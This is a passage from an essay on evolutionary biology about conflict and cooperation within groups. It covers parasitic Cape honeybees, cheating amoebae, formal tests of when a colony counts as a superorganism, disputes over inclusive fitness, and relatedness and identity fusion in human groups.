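Honeybees have a similar lineage. In most honeybees, fewer than 1% of the unfertilised eggs that workers lay develop into females. In the Cape honeybee, from the far south of South Africa, more than 99% do, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. Two nuclei in the egg fuse, which restores the second set of chromosomes without a father. A Cape worker can therefore have daughters who are nearly her clones, whereas other honeybee workers almost always have sons.

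Some Cape honeybee workers enter the hives of a neighbouring African subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. They develop their ovaries, begin to smell like queens and lay eggs, and the host workers raise the parasites' daughters. The hive loses its queen and eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that these invasions have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990. All the parasites in the host's range descend from a single worker, and her clone has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres.

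The parasites have almost no genetic interest in the survival of the host bees, which are not their relatives, but they benefit if the hive lasts long enough for some of their daughters to reach another one. The conflict is between lineages, so the near-perfect relatedness within the parasitic clone does not reduce it.

Inside an ordinary Cape colony, relatedness gives workers no reason to destroy each other's female eggs. They are as closely related to another worker's cloned daughter as to that worker, and on average just as closely related to the queen's daughters. Yet Cape honeybees do destroy workers' eggs, according to a 2003 study by Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks that Teseo and colleagues cite. They may do so because it benefits the colony, as with the raider ants. Cape queens also limit their workers' reproduction. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* attributes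 this to the queen's effect on the secretions of the workers' mandibular glands.

### Amoebae that compete to become spores

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil, mostly as separate cells. When food runs out, the cells release a chemical that attracts others, and thousands of them gather into a small slug that can crawl. The slug then turns into a fruiting body, a ball of spores on top of a thin stalk. About 80% of the cells become spores, which can start new lives elsewhere. The rest die to form the stalk, which raises the spores off the ground and helps them disperse.

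If all the cells in a slug are clones, it makes no genetic difference which of them die to form the stalk. But cells from different strains can gather into the same slug, and then a strain gains by leaving the stalk to the others. Suppose a slug has 1,000 cells, half from a cooperative strain and half from a strain that never makes stalk. If the stalk takes 200 cells, all of them must come from the cooperators. The spores will consist of 500 cheaters and 300 cooperators, so the cheaters' share rises from 50% to 62.5%.

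Every cheater becomes a spore, but only 80% of all cells do, so the cheaters' share grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 each time the cells mix and form fruiting bodies. A mutant that starts as one cell in 10,000 would make up 8% of the spores after 30 rounds and 60% after 39. Soon afterwards, too few cooperators would remain to build a full stalk.

Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tried this in the laboratory for *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity in Dictyostelium* (2011). They started with descendants of a single cell, so any cheaters had to be new mutants. According to WashU's *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, they let the amoebae form fruiting bodies, collected the spores, spread about a million of them on a fresh plate and repeated this 30 times, in 24 separate lines. With so many spores on a plate, a mutant nearly always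 had non-mutants nearby to exploit.

Strassmann, who worked on the experiment, reports in slides that 18 of the 24 lines evolved to cheat their ancestor, taking more than their fair share of the spores when mixed with it. Many clones from these lines could no longer form fruiting bodies or spores alone, though they still did so in mixtures. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, a later study of amoebae that had evolved under low relatedness, links the loss of fruiting bodies to repeated changes in the same receptor.

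Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues also measured how fast mutations build up, to estimate what would happen if relatedness stayed high. They concluded that destructive cheaters arise too rarely, and gain too little within a single body, to spread when each body starts from one cell. They did not evolve populations at high and low relatedness side by side, but Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) did, using the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*. They compared a variant that could fuse with other individuals to one that could not. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that could not fuse, but it fell in every line that could, and spore yield in those lines dropped to about a third on average.

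Wild amoebae have mostly avoided this fate. *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gilbert, Foster and colleagues, 2007) found that relatedness in natural fruiting bodies is high enough to limit the spread of such mutants. Relatedness may be high partly because dividing cells stay close together, so a starving amoeba's neighbours are often its clones. Different strains also tend to separate as they form fruiting bodies, especially if they are genetically distant.

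Cheaters have another disadvantage even when they find cells to exploit. Medina, Larsen and colleagues mixed normal cells with cheaters that cannot make stalk (*In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater*, 2024). The fruiting bodies had shorter stalks and dispersed their spores less well. Nobody has yet found cheaters of this kind in nature.

In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, researchers let equal numbers of eight strains evolve in 12 populations at high relatedness and 12 at low. The strains fared differently under the two conditions, but their ability to cheat did not explain the difference. A strain that does well in mixed groups may have some other advantage, such as faster growth, so it should be called a cheater only if it has been shown to take an unfair share of the spores.

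### Staying together or coming together

Animals and plants grow from cells that stay together after dividing, but *Dictyostelium* forms a group when separate cells come together, and some of those cells may be unrelated.

Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 149 species whose cells stay together with 19 whose cells come together. A species is obligately multicellular if it can't complete its life cycle as single cells. Obligate multicellularity had evolved in nine of the 12 lineages that form groups by staying together, and in none of the five that form them by coming together. If the way groups form made no difference, the chance of all nine falling among those 12 would be less than 1 in 100.

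Species whose cells stay together also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups seemed to be larger and to contain a higher proportion of sterile cells, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

The alga *Volvox carteri* and the amoeba *Dictyostelium purpureum* show that sterility is a poor guide to how far a group has become a single organism. Both species have the same number of cell types, and in both, some cells die without descendants. But only the alga has to live as a group. The amoeba's cells can live separately for many generations.

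Relatedness may not be the whole reason for the pattern. In nearly all the species whose cells stay together, the body also grows from a single cell, and cells with a shared developmental history may find it easier to coordinate. Fisher and colleagues reply that this could explain how cells can specialise, but not why selection favours it. That is a fair point, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of relatedness and shared development when the two nearly always occur together. Habitat may also matter. In *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020) used data on 139 species to examine an older hypothesis that cells come together more often on land and stay together more often in water.

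Coming together also has advantages. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, Driscoll and Travisano (2017) selected yeast for larger size. The cells evolved to stay attached in clusters, and the clusters gathered into bigger groups that outperformed clusters on their own. But fast-growing single cells also joined these groups and shared the benefit without contributing to it.

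### What still needs enforcement among near-clones

Relatedness predicts conflict in these cases better than the kind of creature does. Ants from a single clone have little reason to compete, while amoebae from different strains do compete, even though they have no brains. But high relatedness did not turn every group into a single organism. Three of the 12 clonal lineages in the comparison by Fisher and colleagues can still live as single cells, and the same researchers cite a relatedness of 0.98 in one case where cells come together. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour a cell giving up its own reproduction at that level if its neighbours gain only 2% more than it loses. The main remaining question is whether living as a group produces that benefit.

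High relatedness also has to be maintained, and in ants this requires aggression toward outsiders. Kronauer and colleagues introduced raider ants into other colonies and counted how often the residents bit them, tried to sting them or drummed on them with their antennae. The residents clearly discriminated against the introduced ants in eight of nine pairings of colonies from different lineages, but in only two of ten pairings from the same lineage. Without such hostility, unrelated clones could mix and a lineage like the one in *Pristomyrmex* could spread.

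Mutants can arise inside a colony even if it keeps strangers out. If a mutation makes an ant lay more eggs and work less, her relatedness to her nestmates is zero at the mutated gene, as a cancer cell's is to the normal cells in a body. If each colony started from a single ant, mutants and normal ants would be separated, just as mutant and normal cells are when each animal starts from a single cell. But raider ants probably start new colonies when a group of workers splits off, so mutants and normal ants could pass together from one colony to the next.

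The executions may remove some of these mutants, since an ant that lays during the foraging phase is likely to be killed whatever made her lay. They might not remove a mutant that kept to the cycle but laid more than her share of eggs in the laying phase. Teseo and colleagues point out that a true cheater should do most of her laying in that phase, which is when they saw the fewest attacks.

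## When a group can be treated as one agent with one goal

Biologists often write about an insect colony as if it were a single animal trying to reproduce. Treating a group this way seems reasonable for a body or a colony of raider ants, because the members are nearly clones. It is less clear for most other groups, because their members' reproductive interests differ. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen proposed a strict mathematical test for when a group can be treated as one agent, and most insect colonies fail it.

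### The Price equation

The test relies on an equation that George Price published in 1970. To use it, we give each individual a genetic score, which in the simplest case is 1 if it carries a certain gene and 0 if it does not. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, apply the equation to colonies that each have one breeding queen:

Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *p*).

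Here *p* is a colony's genetic score, *w* is its expected number of surviving offspring relative to the average colony's, and Δ*p* is the change in the average score that natural selection produces in one generation. The covariance measures how much *p* and *w* rise and fall together. A gene therefore spreads if the colonies that carry it tend to leave more offspring.

For example, suppose that half the queens carry a gene, and that their colonies leave 1.1 offspring for every 0.9 left by the rest. Carriers score 1 and the others score 0, so each score differs from the average by 0.5, and each offspring number differs from its average by 0.1. Carriers are above average on both and the rest are below on both, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The gene's frequency therefore rises by 0.05, from 50% to 55%.

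Only the queen's genes count towards the colony's score, because the workers in this model never reproduce. If several members of a group reproduce, the equation needs a second term for selection within groups. In the earlier example of two groups of 100 animals, the cooperators' share rose from 50% to 58.5%. Selection between the groups raised it by 11.45 percentage points, while selection within them lowered it by 2.91. Frank treats the loss within groups as a kind of copying error. For example, a group with 80% cooperators leaves descendants of whom only 77.9% cooperate.

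### What it means for a colony to maximise its fitness

In economics, a maximising agent has a set of options and an objective that ranks them. Suppose a colony can send any share of its workers out to forage, and it raises the most offspring if it sends out 40%. The possible shares are its options, the number of offspring is its objective, and 40% is its best choice. Gardner and Grafen point out that an agent can have a goal in this sense without reaching it. A colony that sends out 60% can have the same goal even though it raises fewer offspring than it could.

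Anyone can describe a group in this way, including a group whose members are constantly at war with each other. The description is justified only if it matches what natural selection does. Alan Grafen had already worked out how to check this for individual animals, and he and Andy Gardner extended the check to groups. It consists of six statements:

- If all groups do as well as possible, no gene is expected to become more or less common.
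- If all groups do as well as possible, no rare new variant will spread.
- If all groups fall short of the best by the same amount, no gene is expected to become more or less common.
- If all groups fall short by the same amount, at least one rare new variant would spread.
- If some groups do better than others, selection can act, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with the groups' relative success.
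- If selection is changing nothing and no rare variant could spread, all groups are doing as well as possible.

If every colony sends out 60% of its workers, all do equally well, so there is no selection between them. But a variant that sends out 40% would spread, and once every colony had it, no other variant could. The reasoning also works in reverse, so a biologist who finds a population that is stable in this way can infer that its groups are doing as well as they can.

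### Clones and equal shares

Gardner and Grafen found that all six statements hold for groups of clones. Selection cannot favour one member's genes over another's when the genes are the same, so only the success of the whole group matters. In this respect, they found no mathematical difference between a group of clones and an individual organism.

They also considered groups whose members differ genetically but can all expect to leave the same number of offspring. Some members may end up sterile, provided everyone had the same chance of breeding. Four of the statements hold for these groups. The exceptions are that a better variant would always spread and that a stable population must be doing as well as possible. Suppose a better nest requires diggers with one new gene and builders with another. A digger with the new gene gains nothing in a group without the right builders, so the population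 may be stuck with the worse nest.

If members differ genetically and compete to reproduce, none of the six statements is guaranteed to hold. Selection can then make every group worse, as it did in the laboratory amoebae that lost the ability to form fruiting bodies.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, question whether clones are the better case. They imagine groups of four in which the members always reproduce equally. Groups with two members of type A and two of type B do better than groups of only A or only B, which do equally badly. If A and B are equally common, neither spreads, even though some groups do better than others. This breaks the link between the groups' success and genetic change, and could not happen among clones.

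But clones are vulnerable if we also consider genes that could arise by mutation. When some members of a clone reproduce more than others, a new gene found only in those members would spread, even if every group were already doing as well as possible. Groups whose members reproduce equally are safe from this. Okasha and Paternotte do not say which comparison is right, but they note that animals typically have both protections. Their cells are nearly identical, and the fair division of chromosomes into eggs and sperm limits competition among genes.

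Sterility also matters less under this test than the five-step argument assumes. Gardner and Grafen conclude that sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a colony to count as a superorganism. A clonal group can pass the test even if every member is fertile, and sterile workers may still conflict with their queen over the sex ratio.

They also conclude that policing cannot have evolved to serve the group's own goal, because a group becomes a single agent only after something has suppressed the competition inside it. Honeybee workers began eating each other's eggs because doing so benefited their own genes. If a hive now behaves like one agent, that is partly a result of this policing.

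### A queen and her sterile workers

In the 2009 model, all members of a group start out interchangeable, which does not fit a colony whose queen and workers differ from birth. Twyman and Gardner therefore modelled colonies in which one queen does all the breeding and a fixed number of workers do none. They considered three cases, in which the colony's behaviour and structure depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both.

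| Group | Statements that hold |
|---|---|
| Clones | All six |
| Genetically mixed, equal expected reproduction | Four |
| Genetically mixed, competing to reproduce | None |
| One queen and sterile workers, queen's genes in control | All six |
| One queen and sterile workers, workers' genes in control | All six, but selection acts only if queen and workers are related |
| One queen and sterile workers, shared control | All six, but selection acts on the workers' part only if they are related to the queen |
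| Several breeding queens, or workers that lay eggs | None |

If the queen's genes determine everything, the workers are like her extra limbs, and the result is the same as for an individual animal. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic and do not think real colonies work this way.

Matters are different if the workers' genes are in control. Suppose that a gene makes workers better at defending the nest. The workers who carry it leave no offspring, so it can spread only if queens with good defenders tend to carry it too. In the model, its rate of spread is

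(effect of the workers' genes on colony success) × (relatedness of workers and queen) × (genetic variation among queens).

If each colony got its workers at random from other nests, relatedness would be zero and the gene could not spread, however much it helped. The six statements would still be true, but only because selection would have no effect. If relatedness were 1/4 instead of 1/2, the gene would still spread, but half as fast, other things being equal.

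Low relatedness is enough here because these workers, unlike a fertile daughter, have no offspring of their own to give up. This may explain why strict monogamy was important when permanent workers first evolved, yet queens in many species later evolved to mate with several males. Once the workers were committed to their role, a queen who collected more sperm and produced more workers had an advantage, even though her workers were less closely related to each other.

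This result is the best support in the formal theory for the claim that members who cannot reproduce have no interests apart from the group's. But it depends on a model without males or females, in which a colony's success is a single number and everyone in the colony gains when that number rises. A real *Formica* colony produces both sons and daughters, and the workers place a different relative value on them than the queen does. Twyman and Gardner acknowledge that such conflicts can seriously harm a colony, even in traits that are not themselves in dispute, and leave the effect of these conflicts on the test to future work.

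The new model also introduces rare variants as complete colonies, as if they had migrated from elsewhere, whereas Gardner and Grafen's 2009 model introduced them as individuals. A better colony can therefore appear all at once, even if it needs several different genes in different members. Twyman and Gardner suggest that with the same change, the two statements that failed for groups with equal reproduction might hold. Okasha and Paternotte had already defended this kind of assumption, arguing that Grafen's theory of individuals makes a similar one, since a better body may also require several mutations at once. How often whole groups of the right kind appear in nature is an empirical question.

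Few colonies meet even the model's basic conditions. If workers lay eggs or several queens breed, selection acts inside the colony and all six statements fail. Twyman and Gardner note that biologists have described a single queen completely controlling reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants.

### Degrees of common purpose

A honeybee hive fails the strict test because about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. That seems too small a reason to deny that its members work together. If a group fails the test, the six statements are not guaranteed, but they may still be very nearly true.

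Gardner and Grafen accept that selection within groups is probably never entirely absent in nature, but they say it may be too weak to matter, and they give honeybees as a likely example. The theory of individual adaptation relies on a similar approximation. It assumes that all of an animal's genes have a fair chance of being passed on, although some genes have more than a fair chance.

Strassmann and Queller start with how much the members of a group share a common purpose. In an organism, nearly every part appears designed to help the whole survive and reproduce. A flock of birds is also complex, but much of its complexity comes from members working at cross-purposes, for example by competing for food or hiding behind each other from predators. An insect colony is much closer to an organism than to a flock, although its members still work at cross-purposes in some ways.

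The way honeybees handle nectar is a good example of a group with a common purpose. When the hive needs more nectar, the bees that process it crowd near the entrance, so a returning forager can unload quickly. She then dances more vigorously, which recruits other foragers. If nectar arrives faster than the processors can take it, she has to wait and does a different dance, which recruits more processors. The hive adjusts its workforce even though each bee knows very little about what the hive needs.

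Ordinary organisms also have internal conflicts. Strassmann and Queller mention stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, harming the body, and conflicts between genes inherited from the mother and genes inherited from the father. Koonin (2026) similarly argues in *The first major transition* that when separate units combine into a larger individual, selection among the parts is partly suppressed but never eliminated. Requiring a group to have no internal conflict before counting it as an organism would therefore rule out every organism.

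Queller and Strassmann later proposed that an organism is something whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict. These two properties do not always occur together. A clone of aphids that merely feed on the same plant has almost no genetic conflict but hardly any cooperation. Such a clone can pass the strict test, whereas a honeybee hive fails it despite being far better organised. Okasha and Paternotte report that Queller and Strassmann would not automatically call a clonal group a superorganism if its members did not interact.

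Part of this disagreement goes back to George Williams, who contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. If each deer runs fast to save itself, the herd is also fast, but its speed did not evolve to benefit the herd. Under the Price equation, part of the increase in fast deer can still count as selection between herds, because herds with more fast deer lose fewer members.

Okasha and Paternotte prefer to ask whether an animal's success depends on the rest of its group after accounting for the animal's own traits. If a fast deer is equally safe among slow companions and fast ones, the herd's speed has no effect of its own. This method, called contextual analysis, removes the misleading evidence for group selection. It cannot be applied statistically to clones, because when all the members of each group are alike, we cannot separate the effect of an animal's own trait from the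 effect of its companions' traits.

The graded approach seems more useful for asking whether individuals' interests diverge from their group's, because it lets us say that a hive is united about nectar but not completely united about sons. The strict test is valuable because it shows exactly what would have to be true for the group's success to predict everything that evolves.

### The dispute over inclusive fitness

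If a worker is not simply part of a larger agent, we need another account of what her behaviour appears designed to achieve. Hamilton's answer was inclusive fitness, which counts the effects of an animal's actions on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's 2010 paper criticised both Hamilton's rule and the broader idea of inclusive fitness, although Wilson had once been among the idea's main proponents.

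They described the workers in an insect colony as "robots" built by the queen, denied that workers were independent agents, and treated the colony as the only level of selection. They also argued that high relatedness was a consequence of social life, not its cause. If they were right, workers would have no interests that could diverge from the queen's.

In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) tested these claims using the same kind of model. In the original version, helpers always stayed with their own mother, and in its simplest form they were genetically identical to her. Liao and colleagues let some of the young move to randomly chosen nests before either staying to help or leaving to breed. If helpers were unrelated to the queen, helping did not evolve even when it raised her birth rate a thousandfold.

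They then compared cases where the offspring's genes control whether the offspring help with cases where the queen's genes do. Helping evolved much more easily under the queen's control. Lower relatedness made helping harder to evolve when the offspring were in control, but easier when the queen was, because she lost little when unrelated young gave up breeding. The two kinds of control gave the same result only when queen and offspring were genetically identical.

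The 2010 paper also claimed that eusociality was very hard to evolve. In its main example, helpers had to increase the queen's birth rate eightfold. Liao and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to an assumption that the first helper was useless until a second arrived. If one helper did half as much good as two, a threefold increase was enough.

In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, Nowak and Allen (2015) replied that Liao and colleagues had distorted the original argument and modelled hypothetical situations unrelated to how eusociality evolved. This objection has some force, because the evidence suggests that the first permanent workers always lived in close families. But the only way to find out whether relatedness matters in a model is to vary it. In their response, *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller,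 Rong and Liao (2015) described Nowak and Allen as arguing that other factors decide which species become eusocial if relatedness is high and constant. They pointed out that this already follows from Hamilton's rule.

The dispute has little effect on when a colony can be treated as one agent. Twyman and Gardner's result comes from tracking the genes that queens pass on and does not assume Hamilton's rule. Viewing workers as robots corresponds to their case in which the queen's genes control everything. Real workers do not fit that case well, since some start laying eggs when their queen dies and others kill their queen's sons.

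A newer dispute concerns what an individual appears designed to maximise. Lutz Fromhage, Michael Jennions and colleagues argue that inclusive fitness wrongly ignores offspring that an animal raises with help from others. They propose "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an animal's own offspring and its effects on relatives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, object that this counts some offspring twice. Suppose each altruist has two fewer offspring and gives its full siblings three more in total. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the true effect is 1/2 × 3 − 2 = −0.5, and altruism declines. But an altruist's siblings tend to be altruists too, and they help it in return. Counting both the help it gives and the help it gets yields 3 − 2 = 1, which wrongly suggests altruism will spread.

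Fromhage and Jennions recognise the problem and propose to count only the difference an animal makes by changing its own behaviour. According to Wild and West, this correction makes Fromhage and Jennions's predictions agree with inclusive fitness again. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which quantity should count as the animal's goal. Wild and West require that the animal can control the quantity and that selection favours genes that increase it. An animal does not control the help its siblings give, so by this standard that help cannot be part of its goal.

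### Whether a colony's goal is more than a way of speaking

None of these models requires an ant or a colony to have intentions. In the formal test, an agent needs only a set of possible traits and a measure of success. Gardner and Grafen say that the choice of measure is largely arbitrary for the idea of a group agent. They chose reproductive success because earlier writers on superorganisms had done so, then asked whether natural selection acts as we would expect if the group had that goal.

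Saying that a group has a goal is still a claim about the group, because it can lead to predictions that turn out to be wrong. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that asking what a trait is for helps biologists derive testable predictions. If a honeybee hive's goal is to raise as many offspring as possible, its foragers should respond to a shortage of nectar, and they do. But some *Formica* workers feed male larvae and then kill them, which they should not do if their colony had the same goal.

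Okasha and Paternotte add that to say a group itself has a purpose, we need evidence that some of its features evolved because they helped the group. When a herd escapes wolves because each deer runs for its life, the deer's individual adaptations can explain everything the herd does, even though it looks as if the herd has the goal of escaping. Honeybees' nectar dances are a much better candidate for a feature that evolved to help the group, since a dance is of little use to a bee without a hive to respond to it.

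A colony's purpose is real in the sense that it explains why certain traits exist. It isn't a goal in the ordinary sense, because the bees in a hive may together hold information about its need for nectar without representing how many offspring it will leave. Similarly, when *Formica* workers kill their brothers, they act against the colony's interest but needn't disagree with it. They pursue something different from what would most benefit the colony only in the sense that selection favoured workers that did this.

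## People: members who reproduce, think and are mostly unrelated

Unlike an ant, a person can know what their group is trying to do, think it is a bad idea and refuse to take part. Most people can also have children, and many of the people they live and work with are not their relatives.

### Who lives with whom

Humans have hunted and gathered for about 95% of our species' existence, so anthropologists look to present-day foragers for clues about the groups in which people evolved. *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) analysed who lived with whom among 5,067 people in 32 foraging societies. The average person lived in a band of about 28 adults, and most members of a band were genetically unrelated. According to History News Network's *New View of How Humans Moved Away From Apes*, fewer than 10% of the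 people in a typical band were close relatives (parents, children or siblings).

Members of a forager camp are mostly unrelated partly because of how couples decide where to live. In other primates, one sex moves to another group at puberty, as SMU's *Anthropologists link human uniqueness to hunter-gatherer group structure* explains. Among foragers, either sex may move or stay. A man might live with his brother and his brother's wife. The wife has brought her sister, whose husband has brought his father. Each of the six has one close relative in the camp and is unrelated to the other four, so their average relatedness is only 0.1.

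Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, interviewed every adult in 15 camps of the Agta, a foraging people in the northern Philippines, and built a family tree from their answers. Only about a quarter of the pairs of adults in the same camp were known genetic relatives.

| Group | Average relatedness within the group |
|---|---|
| Damaraland mole-rats | 0.46 |
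| Meerkats | 0.34 |
| Honeybee workers whose queen has ten mates | 0.30 |
| African wild dogs | 0.27 |
| 34 hunter-gatherer populations | 0.080 |
| Agta adults | 0.074 |

If an Agta woman had one fewer child because she helped a random adult in her camp, Hamilton's rule would favour the help only if that adult had at least 14 extra children as a result. Hill and colleagues suggest that kinship cannot explain the extensive cooperation in bands like hers.

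But marriage also gives people a stake in each other's children. A man is unrelated to his sister's husband, yet that husband's children with her are his nieces and nephews, who are half as closely related to him as his own children would be. Dyble and colleagues measure this shared interest as

*s* = (relatedness to the campmate + relatedness to the campmate's spouse) / (1 + relatedness to one's own spouse).

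For the sister's husband, this is (0 + 1/2) / (1 + 0) = 1/2. It is 0.154 between the average Agta adult and an adult campmate, about twice what blood ties alone would give. At that value, the help would still need to produce at least seven extra children. But people help selectively. The Agta share food widely, though smaller items mostly go to a few closely related households.

Conflict also depends on whether some members are more closely related to the group than others. Where women move in with their husbands' families, an older woman is related by 1/4 to her daughter-in-law's children, but the daughter-in-law is unrelated to any further children the older woman has. The younger woman therefore has less to lose if the two compete for food, and according to one theory of menopause, older women stopped having children partly for this reason. Among the Agta, men and women were about equally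 related to their campmates (0.076 and 0.073), and relatedness changed little with age, so no large group of adults had an obviously different stake in the camp.

Even so, there is a lot of room for conflict. Each couple in an Agta camp can have its own children, instead of everyone raising a queen's, and those children need food that could go to the neighbours' children. At a relatedness of 0.074, Frank's model predicts competition of about 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

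In practice, foragers cooperate far more than that. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* found that unrelated campmates and siblings were the most involved in looking after children among both the Agta and the BaYaka, a foraging people of the Congo Basin. Adults of reproductive age accounted for about half of the unrelated campmates' involvement. Among the Agta, the best predictor of who looked after an unrelated child was reciprocity, which Frank's simple model leaves out.

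Foragers can also leave a group in which they are doing badly, whereas a skin cell cannot move to another body. The average Agta household had relatives, by blood or marriage, in 6.7 of the 15 camps and could move to any of them.

Present-day foragers may differ from ancient ones, since many trade with farmers and live on land unsuitable for farming. Some ancient foragers probably lived in larger, more settled groups. Members of larger groups tend to be less closely related, so if relatedness in ancient groups differed from that in present-day camps, it was probably lower. In a city or a nation, relatedness between two random members is close to zero.

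### Seeing a conflict of interest

These figures describe reproductive interests. To get from them to people's goals, we have to consider what people can think about.

Ants seem unable to think about their colony. In *Ant colonies*, Moffett, Garnier and colleagues (2021) put the typical ant brain at about 250,000 neurons and argue that this is too few to understand everything the colony is doing. An ant in a raiding column does not know where the raid is going. Workers can tell nestmates apart only by broad categories such as queen or soldier, so they have no friends to favour or enemies to avoid within the colony.

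People can compare their own good with the common good and find fault with how their group is run, an ability that worried Hobbes. If a village asks every household to help build a flood wall, a man whose house stands on a hill can see that the wall won't protect him, and he may say that the village should build a road instead.

Interests can diverge without thinking, as when *Formica* workers kill their brothers. But an ant can act on a separate interest only if selection has produced the response over many generations, whereas the man on the hill can notice a conflict that none of his ancestors faced within an afternoon. He can also care about things that have nothing to do with reproduction, such as the view from his window.

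Thinking can also lead him back to the group's goal. He may realise that a flood would ruin the market where he sells his grain, or he may help because his neighbours would otherwise lose their homes. People can also form a goal together, which a hive apparently cannot. The anthropologist Hal Levine, whose commentary appeared alongside Krasnow, in *Ultrasociality without group selection*, describes experiments in which chimpanzees and young children had to work together to get food. The chimpanzees competed for dominance, while the children typically helped each other and divided the food equally, even with unrelated children.

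### Rebelling against genes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins treated animals as machines that genes have built to copy those genes. But he ended the first edition with an exception for people: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." The replicators were genes and memes, his word for ideas and habits that spread by imitation.

Dawkins bases his case partly on foresight. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can favour cheating even when cheating ruins everyone, as happened with the laboratory amoebae that could no longer form fruiting bodies. People can imagine such an outcome and agree to avoid it. In a later edition, Dawkins added that we already rebel in a small way whenever we use contraception.

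Some critics found Dawkins's claim that people can rebel against their genes inconsistent, because genes also build the brain that is supposed to rebel. Dawkins replied that genes can influence behaviour statistically while other influences override them. That seems right, since a woman who inherited a strong appetite may still keep to a diet after her doctor has frightened her into it.

A more serious question is whether contraception is a rebellion at all. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that people follow motives that helped their ancestors reproduce, and do not calculate what would spread their genes now. Krasnow, who works in the same tradition, gives the example of Big Macs, which our evolved tastes push us to eat even though they give us heart attacks. Likewise, if people evolved a desire for sex and affection for any children who resulted, they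 did not also need to evolve a desire for as many children as possible. Contraception then lets them satisfy the desire for sex without having the children it evolved to produce.

Israeli kibbutzim may be an example of a motive responding to the wrong cue. Unrelated children there grew up together in communal nurseries. In 1971, the sociologist Joseph Shepher reported on 2,769 marriages among people raised in kibbutzim and found none between two people who had spent all their first six years in the same peer group. One explanation is that people lose sexual interest in anyone they grew up with, which normally prevents incest but here kept unrelated people apart. Other researchers have questioned whether the peers lacked interest in each other or were following social expectations.

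The two views are compatible if we don't take "rebel" too literally. A couple who use contraception to have more time to travel are probably following evolved motives in new circumstances. This is harder to say of someone who reads about the shortage of kidneys and gives one to a stranger. Her sympathy may have evolved because it helped her ancestors' families and friends, but she used reasoning to extend it to someone she may never meet. Her goal serves neither her genes nor her own health, and she can adopt it without any group asking her to.

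### People who will die for a group

Some people go further and risk their lives for a group whose members are mostly unrelated to them. The psychologist William Swann and colleagues have studied identity fusion, their term for a feeling of oneness with a group. In their simplest test, people choose from a series of pictures in which a small circle, representing the self, increasingly overlaps a large circle, representing the group. People count as fused if they choose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one.

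In experiments published in 2010, researchers asked Spaniards whether they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing several other people. Those who felt fused with Spain were more likely than others to say they would die to save fellow Spaniards or other Europeans, but not Americans.

People can say this without ever having to act on it, so Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, including Swann, surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 war. Most had been civilians until a few months before. The fighters reported very high levels of fusion with their battalions, and those on the front line were as strongly bonded to their battalions as to their families. The survey cannot show that fusion made them fight, because fighting side by side may have caused the fusion.

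Under Hamilton's rule, selection does not favour dying for an unrelated comrade. One explanation is that fusion draws on feelings that evolved towards kin. Swann and colleagues later found that strongly fused people became more willing to die for their country after thinking about characteristics its members shared, whether those were genes or values, apparently because this made the country feel like a family. If so, groups can evoke the motive by imitating signs of kinship, as armies do when they encourage soldiers to call each other brothers.

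People's goals can therefore be closer to their group's goals than their reproductive interests are, which the five-step argument doesn't account for. A fighter with children at home may want his battalion to win more than he wants to survive, even though surviving would best serve his reproductive interests.

### Whether human society is a superorganism

Biologists disagree about whether human groups are anything like an ant colony. In an essay for Bloomberg View, Wilson called the comparison "a bit of a stretch". He granted that people depend on cooperation, specialised work and frequent acts of altruism. But he argued that people divide work by culture, while social insects rely almost entirely on instinct. He also wrote that people are "too selfish to behave like cells in an organism" and will always revolt against slavery.

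The conclusion is reasonable, but selfishness is a poor explanation for it. Body cells cooperate mainly because they are almost genetically identical, not because they are unselfish. A revolt is a strange example of selfishness, since rebels often risk their lives for each other. The Libyan fighters were devoted to their battalions while defying their government.

People usually belong to several groups at once. A nurse may be a mother, a Catholic, an employee of a hospital and a member of a trade union, and if she goes on strike she acts against one group for the sake of another. Group membership is simpler for ants. Moffett and colleagues point out that an adult ant takes on her colony's scent and keeps that identity for life, while human employees join and leave organizations.

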